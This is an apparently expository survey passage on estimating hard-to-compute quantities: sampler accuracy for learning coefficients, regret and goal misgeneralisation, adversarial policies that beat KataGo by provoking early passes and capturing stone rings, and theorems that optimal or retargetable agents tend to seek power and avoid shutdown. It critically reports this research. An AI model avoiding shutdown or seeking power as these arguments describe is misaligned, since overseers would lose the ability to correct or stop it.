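The proof assumes exact samples from a bounded region, but researchers use Langevin samplers, which take small steps down the gradient and add random noise to each one. Instead of a boundary, they use a pull toward w₀ that strengthens with distance. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show that the standard convergence proofs for these samplers don't apply either, because those proofs require the gradient to grow at most in proportion to distance. Their test networks break this condition whenever they have more than one layer.

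The sampler can diverge on the loss w⁴, whose gradient is 4w³. With nβ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, each step subtracts 0.02w³ before adding noise. If the sampler reaches w = 11, the next step takes it to about −15.6, then to 61, and then to −4,400. Smaller steps make this less likely, but the sampler then explores the region more slowly.

### Testing samplers on deep linear networks

Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore ran a known-answer test on deep linear networks. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in sequence. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its minima are degenerate because many combinations of matrices have the same product. A formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the exact coefficient, λ, at the most degenerate minima. For two layers of 100 × 100 weights that learn to output zero, λ is 3,750, whereas half the number of weights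 is 10,000.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers, taking 50,000 steps per estimate. The basic one is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adjust the step size for each weight, and SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum. Exact values for less degenerate minima take a lot of computation, so they compared the two kinds of minimum only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights. The table shows the errors in the estimates at each sampler's best step size.

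| Sampler | Most degenerate minima | Less degenerate minima |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with a wide spread | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | Slightly too high | Consistently too high, with a narrower spread |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Fairly accurate | Fairly accurate, with a narrower spread |

These differences matter because researchers often track the coefficient during training. If a network moves from a more degenerate region to a less degenerate one, λ rises and SGLD's error shrinks, so SGLD would exaggerate the increase. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD overestimate λ.

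The ranking changed in networks with 1 million to 100 million weights, where they tested only the most degenerate minima. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did best and were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, although their lead was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million. Every sampler seemed to have some step size at which its average error was zero, but many SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Researchers also cannot choose the step size by this error in a real network, because they don't know the true value needed to calculate it.

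RMSPropSGLD's failures are easy to notice because its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2 by orders of magnitude when the steps are too large. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually. On a small language model, where the true value is unknown, SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates without any obvious warning.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often each sampler ranked a pair of networks correctly. In the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did this over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, including some steps too small to give accurate values. Ranking different networks may be easier than tracking a single model across checkpoints. The networks in the largest class had 2 to 40 layers and widths of 500 to 3,000, so many pairs must have had very different coefficients, while consecutive checkpoints of one model may differ only slightly.

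The test also leaves out some kinds of degeneracy. In deep linear networks, λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima, but in general half that number is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction, but its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. A sampler could therefore pass the whole test without being tried on a minimum of this kind.

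### Agreement between two proxies

Urdshals and colleagues checked the coefficient on real language models by comparing it with compressibility. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. They rounded each model's weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A model that needs more values is less compressible.

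The number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient. The fits, which exclude some checkpoints, have an R² of at least 0.98 for each model. The paper describes this as an independent check that the estimates carry meaningful information about complexity.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears from the R², because both quantities rise during training, and any two quantities that grow steadily over the same period will be closely correlated. For example, between steps 2,000 and 90,000, the step number and its square root have an R² of 0.97. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the number of values against the training step and got similar curves, which they expected because the estimated coefficient rises with training. The fits therefore do not show that the coefficient predicts compressibility any better than the training step does.

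The estimated coefficients also seem too small to match the theory. They were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. Theory predicts that each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits for a small tolerance ε. With a coefficient λ of 500, d = 6.9 billion weights and ε = 0.5, this gives about 0.00000007 bits per weight, but a weight with just two possible values already takes one bit. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because the formula is meant for much smaller tolerances and leaves out a constant. Still, Urdshals and colleagues list the unrealistic values as a serious problem and warn that the estimates may be systematically biased.

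Their sampling settings may be part of the cause. They set nβ to 30 and took 100 or 200 steps per chain, because the value of β that the theory recommends gave unstable estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland's test used an nβ of about 72,000, so that test's results do not directly show how accurate the Pythia estimates are.

Agreement between two proxies supports both only if they would be unlikely to agree when one of them is wrong. Here, training time alone could produce the agreement. Prequential and requential estimates could also share errors, since both depend on how well the same kind of network learns the data. A stronger test would compare models that are at the same training step and have the same loss, but differ in how much they have memorised. If the coefficient still predicted which models were harder to compress, training time could not be the reason.

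Proxies can be more informative when they disagree. When Urdshals and colleagues compressed the largest Pythia model by splitting its weight matrices into smaller ones, its compressibility levelled off late in training while the estimated coefficient kept rising. At least one of the two measures must have stopped tracking the model's complexity then, though we cannot tell which from this comparison.

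## Optimal policies: regret, exploitability and power

The shortest description of a model is the best of a vast number of candidates, and researchers can only report the best one they have found. They face the same difficulty when they compare an AI agent with the best possible agent. This comparison measures how far the agent falls short at its task, or how much a perfect opponent could win from it. It also underlies the best-known mathematical argument that advanced AI systems would seek power.

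### Value and regret

Researchers usually model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a set of states with a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The value of a policy π is its expected total reward:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible value, V*. The regret of a policy π is the difference V* − V(π).

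In small environments V* is easy to compute. With 100 states and four actions there are about 10^60 policies that always take the same action in the same state, but an algorithm called value iteration doesn't need to list them. It repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. It must cover every state, though, and the board game Go has about 10^172 states, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

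In large environments, researchers therefore replace V* with the value of the best policy they have trained. No policy can exceed V*, so if the values of the trained policy and the agent's policy are exact, the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret, and it is too low unless the trained policy is optimal. If the best route through a maze is worth 0.9, the best trained policy gets 0.6 and the agent gets 0.5, the estimated regret is 0.1 and the true regret is 0.4. The estimate may not be a lower bound if the researcher uses the score of the best single run instead, because a lucky run can score above V* in an environment with random events.

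The error in the estimated regret can be largest where the true regret is greatest. If an agent has never solved a maze, its best and average results are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0. But if the maze has a solution, the true regret is as large as it can be.

### Regret estimates that follow success

Some training methods use regret to decide what an agent should practise on. In unsupervised environment design, a second program chooses the levels (such as particular mazes) where the agent's regret is highest. In theory, once neither program can improve, the agent's largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the two most common estimates of regret in these methods.

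Maximum Monte Carlo estimates regret as the highest return the agent has had on the level minus the return its value network predicts, averaged over the steps of a run. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results beat the network's predictions, counting a step as zero if the result was worse than predicted. The network's predictions can be too high or too low, so neither estimate is a bound on regret.

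Rutherford and colleagues tested both estimates on a simulated robot that has to drive to a goal, using 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, p. Positive value loss was so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered often scored high. When only reaching the goal earns a reward, the regret on a solvable level is roughly 1 − p, so an estimate that rises with p tends to put levels in the wrong order. Because the correlation was slight, the test is better evidence that the estimates miss high-regret levels than that they reverse the ranking.

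The researchers also trained robots with 1 − p as the score, using only solvable levels. This worked well, which suggests that the problem was the estimates of regret and not the idea of training on regret. The score worked poorly when unsolvable levels were included. An unsolvable level gets the highest score, 1, although its true regret is 0 because no policy could do better.

Their own method scores levels by p(1 − p) instead of regret, where p is the agent's success rate, and chooses those with high scores, which the agent solves sometimes but not always. A level that the agent solves 10% of the time has a regret of about 0.9 but scores only 0.09, while a level it solves half the time scores 0.25. The method produced more robust agents than existing methods did in all four test domains, but the theoretical guarantee about the largest regret doesn't apply to it.

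### Regret and goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to that corner works almost as well as looking for the cheese.

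Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the optimum. Ordinary training could stop at this policy, because it only gets close to the optimum. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse could miss nearly all of the available return.

Minimising worst-case regret rules this out. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets later. This assumes that training can include levels with the cheese elsewhere and that the reward is correct in them.

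Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two regret estimates to see how much the choice matters. The first subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the best return it has ever had there. The second replaces that best return with the true maximum, which a graph algorithm can find in their small mazes. Ordinary training on random levels failed unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of them, whereas every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The strongest combination used the true maximum and a program that also edits levels, and it was highly robust in all three test environments even when only 0.001% of the original levels could reveal the wrong goal.

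With the estimated maximum, the same editing program did worse than ordinary training in one environment, where a mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The levels that could expose a mouse fixated on keys had 10 keys and 3 chests. High returns are hard to get by chance when chests are rare, so the best return so far was probably far below the true maximum on these levels. This systematic error was largest on the levels that mattered most, so the program didn't favour them.

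### Exploitability

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best policy depends on the opponent. The minimax value is the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. A policy's exploitability is how far its result falls below this value against a worst-case opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the minimax value is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins 0.25 per game on average, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25. An opponent that has only learned to alternate between paper and rock wins 0.125. A trained opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability because the best opponent does at least as well. If a trained opponent fails to win, the policy may be hard to exploit or the opponent may have been poorly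 trained.

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. They trained an adversary only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its internals. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, that is, without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game.

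The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new adversary, trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

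If each side plays black half the time, the minimax value is a 50% win rate. The adversary's 97.3% win rate therefore shows that exploitability is at least 47.3 percentage points, out of a possible 50. The adversary isn't a strong player, since amateurs can beat it. A human expert learned the ring attack and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

### Defences that worked until the next attack

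KataGo's developer began including ring positions in its training in December 2022. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a later version, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: more training on ring positions, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a vision transformer, which is a different type of network.

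| Program under attack | New adversary's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the rule against early passing | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| KataGo of May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo of December 2023, with more such training | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, against an attack without rings | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
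| The same, against a freshly trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The freshly trained adversary in the table used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it beat. Its win rate fell to 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions per move, but the adversary from the ninth round still won 42% of its games at 65,536 positions per move. The first adversary's low win rate was therefore not enough to show that more search made the program safe.

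A weak attack can also make one version of a program look safer than another. In three of the nine rounds, the latest adversary did relatively badly against the latest program. The final adversary beat all three of those programs, so Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training and that the programs were no more robust than the last one.

Win rates of 42% and 47% are below the minimax value, so they don't prove exploitability under the formal definition. They are still evidence of a specific weakness, because an opponent that loses to amateurs should almost never beat a superhuman program. The defences made attacks require more compute, and defending against a fixed attack took little compute. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

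### The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

An agent with almost any goal might find it useful to stay switched on and keep its options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a theorem. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

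The average is over a distribution of reward functions R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead move to either of two states and stay there, it picks the one with the higher reward, and the power of its current state is 2/3.

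Their theorem about where agents end up has these premises:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent follows an exactly optimal policy for its reward function.
- It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state or cycle of states where it ends up matters.
- One set of these end points contains a copy of another set, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns each end point in the smaller set into one in the larger.
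- The end points in these two sets share no states with any other end point that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

The theorem covers every way of rearranging any given reward function's rewards among the states. At least as many of these arrangements make the larger set optimal as make the smaller set optimal. The shutdown state is a single end point, which the agent cannot leave. If the agent could otherwise reach several end points, most arrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

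*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man to illustrate counting the cases in which staying alive is optimal. Suppose the game can end with death, a cherry or an apple, and these are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, so staying alive is optimal in the other four.

The result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If the cherry and the apple counted as a single outcome, "fruit", death would be best in half the orders instead of a third. The count also gives every order equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

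POWER cannot be computed in large environments because it requires V* for every reward function. Using trained policies instead of optimal ones underestimates each state's power, but it can either overestimate or underestimate the difference between two states. For example, training may do especially badly in the state with more options because there is more to learn there.

### Agents that are not optimal

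One objection to the theorem is that no trained agent in a complex environment is optimal. The theorem uses an optimal agent as an idealisation of a trained one, and the trained agent may lack the property proved for the optimal one. Another objection is that training shapes an agent's goals, so they aren't a random draw from all possible rewards.

If a nearly optimal policy's value is always within ε of the optimum, using it in place of the optimal policy lowers a state's POWER by at most ε(1 − γ)/γ. If two states differ in POWER by more than this amount, the state with more POWER under the optimal policy still has more. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends power-seeking results from optimal to ε-optimal policies.

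Turner and Tadepalli's reply doesn't require the agent to be even near-optimal. They assume only that one can retarget the agent by changing the settings of its decision rule, such as its reward function. If every setting that makes the agent choose from set A has n rearrangements that make it choose from set B, and no two of these rearrangements ever coincide, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

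The theorem covers a wide range of decision rules, including picking a final outcome at random. That rule has no goal, yet it keeps Pac-Man alive two thirds of the time, so a "tendency to seek power" in this sense needn't involve trying to gain power. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses death, because that rule is not retargetable.

Whether real training is retargetable depends on how capable the training algorithm is. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards could have retargeted it to another room. Go-Explore, which solved the game, probably is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, which would make the theorem more relevant as AI improves. But they analysed the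 game only semi-formally, and checking whether training is retargetable for a large modern system would be much harder.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the objection about goals. It considers all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assumes that the agent has learned one at random. The agent then reaches a new situation where it can shut down or continue.

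Training didn't involve the states the agent can now reach, so it doesn't constrain their rewards. Suppose the agent has learned a goal that makes shutdown optimal. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting gives another goal that fits the training equally well. Under the new goal, continuing is better because the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour continuing, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals (90% for nine states) lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

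The argument still assumes that the agent acts optimally on its learned goal, so the objection about optimality still applies. It also requires non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. The assumption of a random goal seems the most doubtful. If training favours goals that extend the developers' intentions to new situations, the number of alternative goals is little evidence of which one the agent will have.

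*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea of power as a common means to many ends has some truth but may have limited predictive value. In many situations, no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the idea gives no prediction. It is more likely to be informative if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

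Empowerment, another measure of an agent's influence, is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and later states. Mutual information is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Finding this maximum requires considering every way of choosing actions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead use "effective empowerment", the mutual information under the agent's actual policy.

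Suppose an agent can enter a room on the left or one on the right. If it chooses each half the time, its action determines one bit of the future, which is the maximum. If it goes left 90% of the time, its effective empowerment is 0.47 bits, and if it always goes left, its effective empowerment is zero. A highly capable agent with a single goal, which always takes the same action in the same state, would therefore score zero. Song and colleagues gave the agents in their test games randomly chosen goals, which made the agents' actions vary, so the score depends partly on the goals researchers choose.

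Even effective empowerment is hard to calculate from text, because the same state can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, converts the text into numerical vectors and learns two scores. One measures how well a later observation fits the current one, and the other also takes the action into account. EELMA estimates effective empowerment as the average difference between the two scores. Training each score maximises a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias can remain.

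Known-answer tests of EELMA used text versions of small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the exact value for each state can be calculated. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the exact values. When the descriptions were paraphrased, its estimates changed little, but a method that counts how often each state follows another became much less accurate because it treats each wording as a separate state.

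Song and colleagues then applied EELMA to web browsing and tool use, where nobody knows the exact empowerment values, and found that estimated empowerment correlated strongly with task performance. This correlation supports using the estimate as a rough measure of capability, but it doesn't show how close the estimate is to the true empowerment, or whether an agent would try to gain more influence than its task requires.

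### The optimum that reward tuning aims for

Developers often tune a language model to produce answers with a high reward while keeping it close to the original model, π_ref. For a given prompt, they look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known solution, which is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). To turn this into probabilities, one has to divide by the normaliser

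Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is a sum over all possible answers. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens each.

Sampling answers from π_ref gives an unbiased estimate of Z, but rare answers can dominate the sum. Suppose one answer has probability 0.001 under π_ref and r/β = 10, while all others have a reward of 0. Then Z is about 23, and the optimal policy would give the rare answer 96% of the time. A sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of missing it, in which case the estimate of Z is 1.

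Without Z, developers can't tell how far a tuned model is from the optimum. The highest possible value of the objective is β log Z, so a policy's regret is β log Z minus the value it achieves. This equals β times the policy's divergence from the optimal one. Developers can still compare two models, because Z is the same for both.

### The best-of-n formula

A simple alternative to tuning is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Researchers, including those who study overoptimisation of reward models, often plot the reward against the divergence from the original model. For best-of-n they commonly calculate the divergence as

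log n − (n − 1)/n

This formula is exact if the model never gives the same answer twice. Let u be the share of the model's answers that are no better than the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has probability density nu^(n−1), and the divergence of this density from the uniform one is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Real models do repeat answers, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is then only an upper bound. Suppose a model gives a good answer with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Best-of-4 gives the bad answer only if all four samples are bad, which has a probability of 0.0001. The true divergence is

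0.9999 log(0.9999/0.9) + 0.0001 log(0.0001/0.1) ≈ 0.105 nats

while the formula gives 0.636, about six times as much. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) For n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9, but the true value stays at about 0.105 because the model already gives the good answer almost every time.

If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. When δ is one in a million and n = 100, the error is at most 0.02 out of a total of 3.6. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers, but it can be far too high for short ones or when the model is confident.

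The formula can only overestimate how far best-of-n moves from the original model, which matters when researchers compare best-of-n with other methods. If best-of-n gets more reward than another method at the same calculated divergence, correcting the formula would only strengthen that result. If it gets less reward, the overestimate may be the reason.

Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate that uses the original model's probability for the chosen answer. In the example with two answers, its average agrees with the true divergence to three decimal places. They conjecture that this average is never below the true value, but have no proof. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture.

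## Integrated information

Integrated information, written Φ (phi), is the central quantity of integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. Unlike the divergence of a best-of-n policy, which has a definite value even when nobody can calculate it, Φ may not have a definite value for the systems that people most want to measure. If the theory were right and Φ could be calculated for any system, researchers could find out whether an AI system is conscious without relying on what it says about itself.

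Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from properties they think every experience has, such as being a single whole with definite limits. They turn each property into a requirement for a physical system. The system's parts must affect one another so that the whole does something they could not do separately. In the theory, the experience is identical to the system's structure of causes and effects. This structure determines what the experience is like, and Φ is the quantity of consciousness.

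### From transition probabilities to Φ

The calculation starts with a set of units, such as logic gates, that are each either on or off. The next step is to set the system to each possible state, including any it would never reach by itself, and record what it does next. The result is a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each next state for each present state. The theory treats all the starting states as equally likely because it is about what the system's mechanism can do, not how often the system does it, as Mayner, Marshall and colleagues explain in *PyPhi* (2018), which describes the standard software.

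The next step is to cut the system into parts, replace every signal that crosses the cut with random noise, and measure how much information this destroys. Suppose units A and B copy each other at every time step. The present state determines the next, so it carries 2 bits of information about the next state. After a cut between A and B, each unit receives only noise, and both bits are lost. If each unit copied itself instead, the cut would destroy no information.

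Integrated information is measured at the cut that destroys the least information. Two separate pairs of this kind carry 4 bits in total, and a cut through both pairs would destroy all 4. But a cut between the pairs destroys nothing, so the integrated information of the four units is 0 and, according to the theory, they are two systems.

In the current version, the loss from the least damaging cut is called system integrated information, or φₛ. It measures loss with the intrinsic difference, which Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, write as the largest value over all states of

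p log(p/q)

where p is a state's probability in the intact system and q its probability after the cut. Sets of units that overlap compete, and only the set with the highest φₛ counts as conscious.

Φ is a different number, calculated for the winning set. A distinction is a group of units within the set that has a cause and an effect beyond those of its parts. A relation is an overlap between the causes or effects of two or more distinctions. Φ is the sum of the φ values of all the distinctions and relations. This sum can be very large, because 30 distinctions that all share one unit in the same state form about a billion relations.

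### What the calculation costs

If we consider only cuts into two parts and ignore signal direction, a system of n units has 2^(n−1) − 1 possible cuts. This is 511 for 10 units, 524,287 for 20, and about 4 × 10^90 for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*.

The full calculation repeats a search of this kind for every group of units, every set of units that the group might affect, and every candidate system. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) reports that the computation PyPhi needs for the previous version, IIT 3.0, grows in proportion to n × 53^n for n units, which is about 1.7 × 10^18 for 10 units and 6 × 10^35 for 20. Without special assumptions, the practical limit is about 10 to 12 units. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* counts only the comparisons between probability distributions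 for a single candidate system and estimates roughly 12^n, which is still about 62 billion for 10 units.

The theory requires the transition probabilities from every state of a system, and a system of 100 on-off units has about 10^30 states. Faster computers would not solve the problem of getting this data either.

### Whether Φ has a value for a brain

If Barrett and colleagues are right, even unlimited computing power would not let us compute Φ for a brain, because the formula uses only the present state, and what a brain does next also depends on its earlier states.

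Suppose a unit always repeats its state from two steps ago, and it is now on. Its next state will match its state one step ago, so the chance that it will be on next depends on how likely each past is, which the mechanism does not determine. Treating all pasts as equally likely gives a probability of one half here. But for some systems, such as a random walk, the result does not converge as one includes more of the past.

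The formula is also hard to apply to continuous quantities, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, because it gives all states equal probability, and no such distribution exists for a quantity without fixed limits. One can divide the voltage into steps, but the result may depend on the steps chosen. *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* reports that average Φ rises with the number of states per unit. According to the theory, one should use the division of space, time and states that gives the highest integrated information. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has investigated how to search all these divisions, and that nobody knows whether the values stay finite as the steps become smaller.

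Supporters of the theory could reply that the world is memoryless at its finest level, and that a brain appears to have memory only because we describe it coarsely. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), recent formulations distinguish fundamental causal events, which have no memory, from their physical manifestations, which may have it. On this view, one could define the missing probabilities by treating all the fine-grained states behind a coarse one as equally likely.

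This would answer the objection about memory only if the finest level also consists of discrete units. However, the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields, for which "equally likely" again has no clear meaning. Barrett and colleagues suggest rebuilding the theory around the geometry of the system's present state, with no reference to past or future states. They admit this would be a major change.

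Even small discrete systems without memory can have more than one value of Φ, because two possible causes or effects of the same group of units can tie for the maximum. Φ then depends on the choice between them.

### Shortcuts and proxies on small networks

Researchers can test proxies for Φ on small networks, where Φ can be calculated exactly. Nilsen and colleagues generated 2,032 random networks of three to six on-off units and calculated Φ for each under IIT 3.0. Φ changes with a network's state, but measures based on recorded activity give one number per network, so they compared each measure with the network's highest Φ.

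| Proxy | What it does | Correlation with highest Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-one | Tries only cuts that separate a single unit | 0.999 |
| Whole-system | Assumes that the conscious set is the entire network | 0.977 |
| Reachable states | Counts the states that some other state leads to | 0.827 |
| Φ* | Measures how much worse one can infer the past after a cut | 0.816 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | Measures how hard the recorded activity is to compress | 0.722 |
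| Stochastic interaction | Measures how much uncertainty a cut adds | 0.537 |
| Mutual information | Follows the earliest version of the theory | 0.306 |

The correlations for cut-one and whole-system are ordinary ones, and the others are rank correlations.

The cut-one and whole-system approximations give upper and lower bounds, respectively, on Φ in IIT 3.0. Cut-one tries fewer cuts and can miss the least damaging one, so it can only overestimate Φ, and its values were 2–4% too high. The conscious set is the one with the highest Φ, so the whole-system approximation, which assumes this set is the whole system, can only underestimate Φ. Its values were typically about a quarter of a unit too low. Both approximations still need the full table of transition probabilities, and the computation they require still grows exponentially, so they extend the calculation to only slightly larger networks.

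The measures usable on a brain did worse than their correlations suggest. In most of the networks the highest Φ was 0 or 1, and much of the correlation came from the difference between these two groups. Without these networks, the correlation fell to 0.698 for Φ* and 0.616 for Lempel–Ziv complexity. For most of the measures, a low score reliably indicated a low Φ, but networks with high scores had widely varying Φ. A low score is therefore better evidence of a low Φ than a high score is of a high Φ, at least in networks of this size.

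Part of the difficulty is that the definition of Φ has changed. Φ* and stochastic interaction both follow IIT 2.0. Nilsen and colleagues calculated Φ for the same states under IIT 2.0 and IIT 3.0 and found a correlation of only 0.622. Even a perfect estimate of the old quantity would therefore be a mediocre estimate of the new one, and the theory has since changed again.

### Measures that move in opposite directions

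There are also many ways to measure integration from data. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classifies them by how they cut the system, which distributions they compare and how they measure the difference. These choices allow 420 combinations, but only a handful meet a short list of attractive requirements.

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures on simulated networks without calculating exact Φ, so their results show whether the measures agree with one another but not which is closest to Φ.

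Two of the six measures come from the same IIT 2.0 formula for the average loss from a cut. One can write this loss either as the information lost or as the uncertainty gained, and the two expressions are equal when all states are equally likely. In recordings of spontaneous activity, some states are more common than others, so the expressions differ. The information lost becomes the "whole-minus-sum" measure, and the uncertainty gained becomes stochastic interaction. Mediano and colleagues consider them equally valid versions of the original.

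Their simplest network has two units. Each unit's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus random noise. The table shows the formulas' results, in nats, for independent noise and for noise with a correlation of 0.9 between the two units. Causal density, another of the six, is the average amount of information passing from one unit to the other.

| Measure | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
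|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | 0.09 | −0.45 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Causal density | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Two versions of one formula move in opposite directions, and one of them becomes negative. As the correlation approaches 1, the units turn into copies of each other, and *Measuring Integrated Information* argues that a good measure should then fall to zero. Causal density and two other measures do fall to zero in this network. Stochastic interaction grows without limit, and another measure doesn't change.

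The measures agreed better when Mediano and colleagues used them to rank six networks of eight units with independent noise. Most measures ranked a one-way ring first, and all ranked the fully connected network last. But two measures gave the same ranking as a control that calculates how much information the whole network's past carries about its present, without any cuts. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the measures detect integration.

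### The perturbational complexity index

The most successful measure to come out of the theory is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). A magnetic pulse applied through the skull stimulates the brain, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. The index is high if the response is varied and hard to compress. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, the response stays close to the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode, so the index is reliably lower than in people who are awake.

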